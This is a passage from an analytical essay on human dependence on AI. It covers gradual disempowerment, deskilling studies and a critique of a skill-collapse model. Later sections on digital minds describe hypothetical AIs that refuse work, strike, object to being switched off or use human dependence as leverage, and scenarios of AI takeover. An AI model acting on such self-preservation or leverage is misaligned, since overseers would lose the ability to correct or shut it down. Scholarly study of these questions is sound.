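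The hospital could instead train new nurses while the system is still running and switch it off when they are ready. This would cost money, but far fewer patients would die than in a sudden shutdown. Kaczynski's comparison with suicide fits a sudden and total shutdown much better than a gradual withdrawal. The imaginary author in *Erewhon* made a similar proposal, to give up only the machines that people could spare. But a gradual withdrawal requires paying for nurses the hospital does not yet need, which a hospital competing on cost may be reluctant to do.

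Sienicki and Sienicki point out an obstacle besides cost, which is that a harmful process may run across several organisations, so stopping one component leaves the others working. Every extra copy of the faulty system must also be stopped. Switching off the source doesn't undo what other people and machines have already done with its output. However, automatic limits can halt a system on a warning sign before anyone understands the problem, which would partly solve the problem of speed that Wiener raised.

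### Whether obedient AI would prevent the drift

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its user specified, because society as a whole could still drift away from human interests. In the freight example, both companies could own perfectly obedient systems and still end up in a position neither wanted. An obedient robot army would not protect citizens if it obeyed a government that no longer needed them.

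This reply is convincing but incomplete. People who disliked where things were heading could tell their AI systems to help them change course, for example by negotiating an agreement between the two freight companies and checking that both kept to it. Kulveit and colleagues similarly propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests, along with better forecasting and bargaining tools. Obedient AI could make it easier for people to cooperate against the drift, though it would not guarantee that they did. Much would depend on who could afford the best systems. A person whose work no longer earned anything might have a far weaker advocate than a large corporation.

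Another hope is that people would notice what was happening and organise to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues think this is uncertain, because companies that profit from replacing people would spend part of their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion. Sienicki and Sienicki are somewhat more hopeful, because aviation, nuclear energy and medicine all developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards. Institutions can therefore adapt, but they might not adapt to AI quickly enough.

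People might also keep their influence by owning shares in the companies that replace them. Kulveit and colleagues counter with an argument by Beren Millidge (2025), who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. But many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, so their history is better evidence that owners can lose relative influence than that they would become unable to feed themselves. Share ownership also would not help people who have no shares.

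### How powerful the machines would have to be

AI systems could become very powerful without people losing anything. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of power. "Power to" is the capacity to do things, and one party can gain it without taking it from another. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and influential, but the patients gain as well. "Power over" is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. Bales calls it domination when someone holds this power illegitimately, which disempowers the people under it. In Bales's account, people could also lose power through incapacitation, where they lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, or disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

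Bales finds that the most radical forms of human disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment, and he considers the case for expecting such empowerment speculative. That case depends largely on whether AI systems will have goals that range over vast scales and long periods. A system asked for advice on one stock trade has little use for control of civilisation, whereas one that seeks as much money as possible, forever, might see even minor human interference as a threat. The case also requires that force serve an AI system's goals better than trade would. A system that attacked people would risk retaliation, perhaps by people with AI systems of their own, and might achieve more by hiring people instead.

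This finding tests the argument about drift only indirectly, because Bales is writing about AI systems that seize power. The argument from Kulveit and colleagues does not require any AI system to have unlimited goals, or even to act deliberately. Bales allows that many systems with modest goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise people, but he leaves that possibility for separate work.

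For this drift to occur, however, machines would have to outcompete people in almost every role that now gives people influence, including those of soldier, official, customer and friend. If people remained necessary in even a few important roles, they might keep some bargaining power. Relative disempowerment requires much less and could begin while people still did much of the work.

People can also disagree about how bad relative disempowerment would be. Bales imagines a future in which people keep most of the Earth's resources and flourish there, while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. He leaves it somewhat open whether this would count as disempowerment, because that depends partly on whether it would be undesirable. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, hold that humanity would suffer an enormous loss even if living standards did not fall, because it could no longer direct the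 economy's resources to the ends it chose. Someone who cares mainly about living standards might disagree and happily accept the 16% share in the earlier example.

Predictions about this gradual loss of control are mostly personal judgements. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimated in 2024 that there was a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result, most probably between 2030 and 2040. The mechanisms described in *Gradual Disempowerment* are not enough to calculate such a probability.

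Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. If AI took over much of the work but people kept their incomes and political influence, that would count against the theory. Most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues see no effect of AI on employment at their firms, so it is too early for such a test.

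## The view that people lose the abilities they hand over

A society can take work back from machines only if it has people who can still do it. Some writers fear that there will be too few of them, because abilities fade without practice and young people have little reason to learn what a machine already does well. Often the only substitute for a thinking machine is a person with the same skill, so without enough such people, dependence would meet the second of the four conditions, that no substitute is ready in time.

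### The enfeeblement argument

Writers on AI risk use the word "enfeeblement" in two ways. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) applies it to people who become physically or mentally weaker because AI systems help them or interfere with them. It recommends tracking attention span, literacy, numeracy, working memory and social skills to detect a general decline. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) is more concerned with the loss of know-how, and uses the word to mean that humanity has delegated so much that it can no longer govern itself.

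Hendrycks and Mazeika, who class enfeeblement as a speculative hazard, expect it to happen in stages. AI does more and more work faster and more cheaply than people, and organisations hand over control to keep up. People lose their economic role, and those who have lost their jobs struggle to get back into industries that AI has partly automated. People then have few incentives to acquire knowledge and skills. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that people might come to depend on AI systems even for their basic needs. Few people would learn to balance a power grid without an economic reason, though millions still play chess despite computers having long been better at it.

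In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching so that civilisation could continue. They had no alternative, because a book is useless until somebody reads and understands it. A machine that can both store knowledge and act on it removes the practical need to teach the next generation. Russell thinks that once this need is gone, the resulting loss of ability will be very hard to reverse, and that the remedy is a culture that values ability and autonomy.

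The loss could also reinforce itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that people who rely on AI for advice may lose the ability to recognise when the advice is inappropriate. They would then see fewer reasons to overrule it and get even less practice judging for themselves.

### Krook's comparison with conservatorship

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that always acts in people's best interests, and still expects people to lose their abilities. If the AI chooses better careers, homes and partners than people do, anyone who chooses alone gets worse results. Following its advice is sensible every time, but people who always follow it stop practising making decisions.

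Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a judge takes away an adult's right to run their own affairs and gives it to a guardian. The best-known case is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money, work and daily schedule from 2008 to 2021 while she went on performing around the world.

The case shows how oppressive it can be to have someone else make every decision, even supposedly for one's own good. It is weaker evidence of deskilling, because Spears plainly kept her abilities and lacked only the right to use them freely. Krook infers from the thirteen years she waited that humanity might also need a long time to regain its skills, but she was waiting for a court to restore a right. A judge can also end a conservatorship. If people had handed every decision to an AI, there might be no outsider who could restore their freedom, and they might not be capable of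 using it if they got it back.

Krook holds that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy. Much of the argument depends on this premise, and many people would reject it for at least some decisions. Krook acknowledges the case of self-driving cars, citing insurance data in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Krook responds by imagining a car that puts so much weight on safety that it won't take its owner to a friend's birthday party in the rain. That would be a real loss of freedom, but a person who gave up driving could still make other decisions, such as how to vote.

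### Operators who must step in

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a narrower problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about factories, power stations and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable. They then leave the operators the tasks they could not automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

People are bad at both monitoring a machine and taking over when it fails. They cannot stay alert for much more than half an hour while watching a display on which almost nothing happens. When the machine fails, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than the routine work required but has had much less practice. Bainbridge also noted that the first operators of automated plants had learned the work by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same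 skills.

A more reliable machine can therefore leave people less prepared for when it fails. If a hospital's triage software crashes every month, its nurses get twelve chances a year to practice without it, but if the software crashes once in ten years, many of them will get none. Bainbridge concluded that the automated systems that need human help least often may need the most investment in training.

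### Skills that people lose

Colonoscopy offers the most direct test of whether AI weakens experienced professionals. Near the end of 2021, four Polish clinics installed an AI system that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. Because the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) could compare 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

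Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate in examinations they did without AI was 22.4%. The difference remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

The doctors may have started to look less carefully because they had become used to waiting for the AI to mark something. They can hardly have forgotten how to do a colonoscopy in three months, during which they regularly worked without AI. A habit of looking less carefully could be as dangerous for patients as a lost skill, but it might be easier to correct. The decline may also have had nothing to do with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that Budzyń and colleagues did not randomise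 the before-and-after comparison, so seasonal variation, a longer trend or a different mix of patients could explain the decline. The review found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had an AI system, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

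| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. They also seemed to do better afterwards, but the three with the lowest detection rates did few examinations in that last phase, which raised the group's average. The improvement disappears once the analysis accounts for differences between the doctors. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but found neither learning nor deskilling.

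The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, the detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%. The corresponding figure in Poland was 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89, so a modest decline in both countries would fit the data. The data would also fit no decline in Norway and a real one in Poland, where the doctors kept switching between working with AI and without it.

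Research on pilots is older and concerns autopilots, which can do far fewer things than current AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about control by hand. In their simulator tests, long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew manual approaches less accurately than short-haul pilots.

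### Skills that people never learn

Most experiments on AI and ability study people who are still learning. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) distinguishes using existing skills from forming new ones, and argues that difficulty is part of how people learn. A tool that removes the difficulty from a task may therefore keep people from learning to do it.

In the best-known trial, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied about a thousand high-school mathematics pupils over four 90-minute sessions. One group practised with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and solved 48% more of the practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of solutions. Their practice results improved by 127%, and they did about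 as well on the exam as pupils who had practised without AI. The first group had learned less from the exercises rather than forgotten mathematics they already knew.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among working programmers, in research connected with the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers to write two short programs with Trio, a programming library that none of them knew. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could produce the full solution. All then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the programs about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

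Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how the engineers used the assistant. Four who let it do all the work averaged 39%, and four who relied on it to fix their errors averaged 24%. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, nearly as much as the engineers without AI. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in the subject. The engineers took the quiz minutes after the task, so it didn't measure what they would remember a year later.

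Other trials, which Fan reviews, point in both directions:

- Liu and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 1,222 adults and found that AI help improved their immediate results but harmed their later work without it. The harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints.
- Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.
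- Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested 211 students under supervision and found that access to AI raised their unaided scores, with most of the gain still present a week later. Students who had the AI explain concepts gained the most.
- Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 adults practise empathic communication while an AI judged and guided their attempts. They improved greatly.

Together, the trials suggest that AI harms learning when it does the exercise for the learner and can help when the learner still does the work. It is unclear whether most people will use it in the more demanding way. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, although weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed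 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers. Among ordinary users, a pattern of practice typical of AI reliance was associated with slower improvement. There was no such association among users linked to two elite contests that forbid AI, perhaps because only people who had kept learning could qualify.

Fan warns against drawing conclusions about whole populations. The trials are small, and the companies that record millions of conversations with AI do not measure what users can do without it. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) examined 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform that does have built-in tests. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones.

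The difference between losing a skill and never learning it matters for long-term dependence. A doctor who has grown careless can probably recover with practice, and can teach others in the meantime. If a whole generation never learns the skill, everyone who could teach it will eventually retire. Fan observes that societies adapted to earlier technologies mainly by educating the next generation, so damage to education would also weaken their usual way of recovering.

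### Fewer people in training

People may also stop learning a profession because they no longer expect to work in it. Krook cites a study by Kunst of more than 160 countries, which found that technological change since the 1950s had greatly reduced the number of craft jobs in manufacturing. Workers lost access to the jobs in which they would have learned the skills. Similarly, Fan cites early evidence that firms adopting AI are hiring fewer junior staff.

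Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years these programmes lost 18% of their undergraduates and 27% of their graduate students, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Students therefore seem to have chosen other subjects, which press reports attribute to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs.

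Some young researchers also doubt they have a future in their field. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% thought their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. They were reporting expectations, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond.

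Researchers can now publish work they do not fully understand. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), by the programme committee of a leading conference in theoretical computer science, gives this as a reason for the conference's experimental rules. Authors may use AI, but each paper needs a video in which one of them explains the work. The rule shows that a profession can notice the problem early and respond. The video is a limited test, however, because a person can learn to explain one proof without being able to find the next one.

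None of this shows that an ability is disappearing. The United States may need fewer programmers, as it needs fewer typists, and computing had grown very quickly before the decline. But shortages of expertise take years to appear. A student who chooses another subject in 2026 may leave no visible gap until about 2050, when an employer looks for someone with twenty years' experience.

### A model of sudden collapse

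Park, Kim and Han (2026) argue in *The enrichment paradox* that human ability could collapse suddenly as AI improves. Their mathematical model is partly inspired by bacteria that live inside insects and have lost most of their genes. They assume that people need some ability in order to learn more, learn by practising, and forget what they do not use.

In the model, H is human ability, D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, and K is the ability of the AI. All three run from 0 to 1. The first equation gives the rate at which human ability changes:

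dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term on the right-hand side represents learning. Its speed depends on α, and it stops if people delegate everything, because 1 − D is then zero. The small number ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, lets people begin to learn even if they have no ability. The second term represents forgetting, which happens at the rate β and grows with delegation.

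If H is 0.8 and α and β have their standard values of 0.05 and 0.03, people who delegate a fifth of their tasks gain about 0.006 through learning in each unit of time and lose about 0.005 through forgetting, so their ability slowly grows. If they delegate half, they gain 0.004 and lose 0.012, so their ability declines.

The second equation describes how delegation changes:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

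People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the gap. They also copy one another, so delegation spreads faster when average delegation in the population, D̄, is high, and δ sets the strength of this social pressure. Together, the two equations create a vicious circle in which people who delegate more become less able, which widens the gap between them and the AI and gives them more reason to delegate.

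Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with some random variation, and repeated this 50 times for each level of AI ability. Human ability stayed above 0.80 as long as AI ability was below 0.80. Beyond that it fell steeply:

| AI ability (K) | Human ability at the end (H) |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

They place the threshold at about 0.85, where a small improvement in AI reduces people's ability the most. It moved between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied their assumptions. The threshold appears only in the simulation. In the equations, a society with full ability and no delegation remains stable until K reaches 1, but random variation in the simulation pushes people into dependence at lower values of K.

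Park and colleagues connected K to real systems by dividing AI models' scores on four professional tests by those of human experts. The ratio was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. Taken literally, these ratios mean that AI crossed the threshold years ago. But the simulation's time steps do not correspond to weeks or years, so nobody can say when the collapse should have become visible. Park and colleagues also accept that test scores may overstate what AI can do in practice.

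### How well the evidence supports the model

Park and colleagues call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact". They think existing evidence supports the model's rates of forgetting, but not yet the sudden collapse.

Even the rates of forgetting are doubtful. Each comes from a single result, which leaves no other data to check it against. For education, Park and colleagues use the 17% gap in the trial by Bastani and colleagues, which measures what pupils failed to learn, not what they forgot. For medicine, they use the Polish colonoscopy study, but the Norwegian trial would give a rate close to zero. For aviation, they assume that if 38% of pilots fail a test, pilots have lost 38% of their ability. But if every pilot slipped from just above the pass mark to just below it, all of them would fail despite losing very little ability.

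Their main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With only three adjustable numbers, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Pupils sat the last of these tests before ChatGPT existed, so the spread of internet access serves as the measure of delegation. Countries also differ from one another far more than their scores change over time, so a model that starts each country near its actual score will fit well whatever its assumptions about forgetting.

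Three shared numbers cannot explain why Finland started so far above Indonesia, so the model presumably takes each country's starting point from the data. Park and colleagues compare it with simpler models using BIC, a score that penalises extra adjustable numbers and is better when lower. Their model scores 521, against 547 for steady exponential decline and 541 for straight lines. If the 15 starting points also count as adjustable numbers, its score rises to about 590, worse than both.

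These data could not reveal a threshold either. Average scores across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by only 5.6%, and Park and colleagues attribute the small decline to tools that were still in the safe range. They also acknowledge that curriculum reforms, the pandemic and demographic change may have contributed.

### How quickly people could relearn

The most alarming claim in *The enrichment paradox* is that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. The equations do not bear this out. If AI is gone, D is zero, and the first equation becomes

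dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

The time that people need to get from no ability to one half is then

t = ln[(0.5 + ε) / (0.5ε)] / [α(1 + ε)]

With ε at 0.01, this is about 4.6/α. The paper's supplement instead uses 1/(αε), or 100/α, which is more than twenty times as long. That would be roughly right if people kept learning at their slow initial rate, but in the model they learn faster as they improve. With α at 0.05, the correct answer is about 92 time units, not the supplement's 2,000. Elsewhere the paper gives 77.8, which is almost exactly what the equation yields for people who start with an ability of 0.01.

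With the same standard values, recovery is quicker than decline. If people delegate everything, their ability falls from 0.5 to 0.01 in about 130 time units, and without AI it climbs back in about 78. A ten-year decline would therefore take about six years to reverse.

The speed of relearning depends mainly on α, since making ε a hundred times smaller only doubles the time. The PISA data gave a much lower α of 0.013, apparently per year, and at that rate recovery from zero would take about 350 years. But the rate of forgetting from the same data is so low that people would lose only 4% of their ability after a decade of total delegation, so they would have little to relearn. An α of 0.013 is also implausibly low. Every child begins with no mathematics, and many become competent within 15 years, which implies an α of at least 0.3.

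The model leaves out the teachers those children have, so learning in it does not slow down when the last expert has died. It also assumes that people can go without the work for years while they practise, and that they do not resume delegating, as they probably would if the AI were still available. If any of these assumptions is wrong, recovery could be much harder than the equation implies. The irreversibility would then come from the loss of teachers, time or will, which the equation does not describe.

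### Practising without the machine

The model also offers a remedy. Park and colleagues simulated rules that require people to do a fixed share of their tasks without AI, with AI ability at 0.90:

| Share of tasks without AI | Human ability at the end | Change from no rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 | |
| 10% | 0.218 | +37% |
| 20% | 0.305 | +92% |
| 30% | 0.418 | +163% |
| 40% | 0.528 | +232% |

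The third and fourth tenths each bring nearly twice the gain of the first. Breakdowns also help by forcing people to practise. Human ability ended at 0.127 if the AI never failed and at 0.346 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time. This agrees with Bainbridge's point that reliable machines leave operators unprepared.

Park and colleagues favour the 20% rule, or one working day a week without AI, and claim that it would preserve most of people's ability. But in their own simulation, people who follow the rule start at about 0.8 and end at 0.305, losing more than half of their ability. Only the 40% rule keeps them above 0.5, and few employers would accept two days a week without AI. These numbers deserve little weight, though, because they come from the same doubtful rates of forgetting. There is much better evidence that regular practice preserves skill, and aviation authorities already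 encourage pilots to fly by hand.

Such a rule would mainly protect people who already have the skill. Apprentices might need to do most of their work without AI at first, or use a version that gives only hints, as one group did in the trial by Bastani and colleagues.

### What people do with the time they save

The usual reply to fears of deskilling is that people who hand over one task get better at another. Accountants who no longer add up figures, for example, can spend their time on tax planning. On this view, studies that test people only on the task they delegated will always find a loss, because they don't measure improvement at other tasks.

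Park and colleagues tested the reply by adding a second skill to their model. If AI takes over the first skill and people do not use the time they save, the first skill collapses and the second stays the same. If they spend all of that time practising the second skill, their average ability rises slightly. But if AI becomes good at both skills, both collapse, however people divide their time. The benefit exists only while AI is much better at one skill than the other.

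This result follows largely from how Park and colleagues set up the test. It includes only two skills, so people have no other skill to turn to once AI has mastered both, whereas real people can take up work that did not exist before. Still, the reply holds only if there is something worth practising that AI does not do as well. Accounting software left its users plenty of such work, but AI that is good at most kinds of thinking may leave much less.

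Many people now spend time checking what the AI has produced. Krook cites a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025) of 319 people who use generative AI in their jobs. They reported doing less of the original thinking and more work to verify and combine the AI's answers, and those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. If checking were a separate skill, people could become expert at it while forgetting how to do the work themselves. The trial by Shen and Tamkin gives some reason to doubt that it is separate, because the engineers who had used AI fell furthest behind on the questions about finding errors in code.

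## The view that the machines may have interests of their own

A society that could not function without its machines would face a further difficulty if people could wrong those machines. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, say that something has moral status if it or its interests matter to some degree for its own sake. A hospital owes nothing to ordinary triage software, but it might have substantial obligations to software that could suffer, which it would have to weigh against its patients' needs.

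Mogensen and colleagues say the more standard view is that moral status requires the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experience. Some philosophers think that certain kinds of goal-directed agency might be enough, even in a system that feels nothing.

### When switching off becomes a wrong

Over ten years, the hospital with the faulty triage system would lose 50 patients by leaving it on and 40 by switching it off. But suppose the system consists of 1,000 separate minds, which would be deleted if it were switched off. The hospital's manager thinks there is a 10% chance that they have moral status and that, if they do, deleting one is a fifth as bad as a human death. Deleting them all is then as bad, in expectation, as 20 human deaths (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2). This brings the total for switching the system off to 60, compared with 50 for leaving it on, so the manager leaves it on.

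If p is the chance that the minds matter, n is their number and w is the badness of deleting one that does, the earlier condition for stopping becomes

h × T > C + p × n × w

Nobody knows how likely digital minds are to be conscious. Mogensen and colleagues report that in 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested a probability of roughly 5% to 10% that the language models of the time were conscious, and of at least 25% that conscious systems would exist within a decade. It is also unclear how to count digital minds. Shiller points out that one model on one cluster of chips might supply a hundred virtual friends, which could count as one mind or a hundred.

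Much of the problem goes away if the hospital stores the minds instead of deleting them. Bostrom and Shulman recommend keeping enough information about the most advanced systems to reconstruct them later, and suggest that spending around 0.1% of the cost of running a system on storage may be reasonable. Switching a system off would then be more like putting a patient into a coma than killing one. Anthropic already keeps the weights (the numbers that training produces) of its retired models, according to Spider's Web's *Nie cierpi, nie czuje i nie ma praw* (2026). But weights alone do not preserve what a running copy had learned or remembered, so Bostrom and Shulman would ideally store the final state of every copy too.

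Moral status could also be a reason to stop using a digital mind. If the triage system suffered while it worked, the hospital would wrong it by leaving it on, but patients would die if the hospital turned it off. People would then recognise the wrong but depend on the system too much to end it.

### Consent and refusal

Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should use an AI for work without its informed consent if it can give consent. Even an AI with no feelings might refuse to work, because it was badly trained or has picked up a goal that the work obstructs, and engineers would treat that refusal as a fault and correct it. If the AI had moral status, its refusal might be justified, and some people would take its side. Copies of one model would tend to refuse together, so a strike could affect every hospital using that model at once.

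Engineers could try to design an AI that always agrees to what it is asked to do. Bostrom and Shulman do not think it generally wrong to give an AI particular motivations, but they doubt that engineered consent is enough protection. They also worry that companies could copy the minds that comply. If 99 out of 100 different minds declined a miserable job, a company could make a million copies of the one that accepted, and its entire workforce would have agreed to the work. Market demand for compliance could in this way produce what they call "an enormous exploited underclass".

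Consent is real only if the worker can refuse. A power company could hardly risk asking its AI system whether it is willing to work unless the company had engineers in reserve who could take over if the system refused.

### Willing servants and self-determining minds

How likely the machines are to refuse depends on what they want. The psychologist Lucius Caviola distinguishes two kinds of digital mind, both of which can fare better or worse. Willing digital servants are content to be property, have no rights and let their owners switch them off. Self-determining digital minds want freedom, object to being switched off, and demand pay, legal protection and civil rights. Caviola expects many minds to fall in between.

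Companies would seem to have every reason to build only servants, but Caviola lists several ways in which the other kind might appear:

- Customers may find a companion that wants nothing for itself inauthentic, and pay for one with a will of its own.
- A convincing replica of a dead relative, or a digital copy of a living person's brain, would presumably want what the original wanted.
- An AI agent built to pursue difficult goals may come to value its own freedom because freedom helps it to succeed.
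- Servants whose values can change may come to care about autonomy, as people's moral views change over generations.
- Some people may think it wrong to create a mind for servitude, and insist on minds that can want more.

Philosophers disagree about whether it would be wrong to create digital minds that are happy to serve. Mogensen and colleagues note that a world of happy servants can look like a moral tragedy, yet they find it hard to say why creating such beings would be wrong. If it is not wrong, willing servants would remove the threat of a strike, but not the risks of crashes, deskilling or the slow loss of human influence.

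### Machines as voters

Self-determining minds might ask for the vote, and software multiplies much faster than people do. If a country of 50 million people gave the vote to a million digital minds and their number doubled every month, they would be the majority within six months. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

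Welfare payments would come under the same strain. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income paid equally to humans and digital minds in their earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). If the same country had $1 trillion a year to distribute, its 50 million people could each receive $20,000. If 950 million digital minds were also entitled to the income, everyone would get $1,000, which might keep a computer program running but would not feed a person.

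Shulman and Bostrom suggest rules that people might accept for themselves if they could copy themselves at will. Anyone who made copies might have to share one vote with them, for instance, or put up money in advance for their upkeep. Such rules would be fairer than a simple ban on machine voters, but a legislature would need to pass them before the copies had enough votes to stop it.

Caviola argues that humanity could lose control in this way by granting the rights voluntarily. Voters might come to see refusing them rights as a form of slavery. A court might decide that existing law already protects some digital minds, or legislators might find it convenient to let AI systems own property and sign contracts, as companies do. Each step would be hard to reverse. In a survey by Caviola and Bradford Saad (2025), experts predicted that within ten years of the first digital mind, about half of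 citizens would support basic protection from harm and about a third would support wider civil rights.

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. A majority of digital minds that shared our values and cared equally about everyone's welfare might therefore decide, regretfully, that humans were a poor use of energy. Caviola also sees reasons for such minds to treat people well, including abundant resources, gratitude and respect for existing law, and suggests that humans and digital minds might govern separate territories. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that giving humans 0.01% of a vastly richer world's resources could satisfy both sides almost completely.

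This chain has many steps, and Caviola is very unsure how plausible it is. Most people today doubt that AI can be conscious, and those who came to believe it could still protect digital minds from cruelty without letting them vote. Companies, for example, have legal rights in most countries but cannot vote in national elections.

Human dependence on digital minds could make it harder to stop at modest protections for them. Caviola notes that minds without rights might use people's growing dependence on them as leverage. Dependence could also strengthen their moral claims under contractarian theories, which treat morality as an agreement that the parties would have reason to accept. Bostrom and Shulman write that, on such views, an AI able to help or harm people greatly may deserve more weight. They also warn that such an approach comes close to "might makes right".

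### Owners who deny the wrong

People might also refuse to recognise the machines' interests because they profit from the machines' work. Robert Long, a philosopher who runs the research group Eleos AI, told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that people are especially bad at caring about unfamiliar minds when they can make a lot of money by not caring.

British slavery is a well-documented case. From the 1780s, Caribbean planters and the merchants who traded with them argued against abolition on the grounds that the plantations sustained British shipping, customs revenue and the supply of sailors for the navy. They also argued that Parliament had long recognised enslaved people as lawful property, and that enslaved people lived better than the poor in England. When Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833, it granted the owners £20 million, around 40% of the government's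 annual spending. The roughly 800,000 people the Act was to free received nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838.

Slave owners had exaggerated how much Britain needed slavery. Jamaica's sugar output fell steeply after emancipation and many planters were ruined, but Britain kept growing richer and bought sugar elsewhere, some of it from places that still had slavery. A claim that society cannot survive without a practice deserves suspicion when it comes from the people who profit most from it. The claim could still be true of AI if machines ran the power grid and no human could.

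The Irish Times' *‘I apologised to Claude’* (2026) asks whether conscious AI would make its maker "a kind of benevolent slave owner". The comparison can only be about how owners behave, because enslaved people were human beings who undeniably suffered, whereas it is reasonable to doubt whether AI suffers. Enslaved people also wanted their freedom, and they said so, ran away and rebelled, whether or not their indispensable labour gave them any power. Rodriguez's *Robert Long on how we're not ready for AI consciousness* (2026) notes that developers, by contrast, may be able to give an AI drives that match its users' aims.

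In one respect, reform might be harder for AI than it was for slavery. Few British voters owned slaves, so for most of them supporting abolition meant only higher taxes and more expensive sugar. Many voters now use AI, so they would be judging a practice that benefits them. Factory farming may be the closer parallel. Mogensen and colleagues point out that it developed even though people already thought animals deserved concern, and blame a mixture of convenience, cost, secrecy and wilful blindness.

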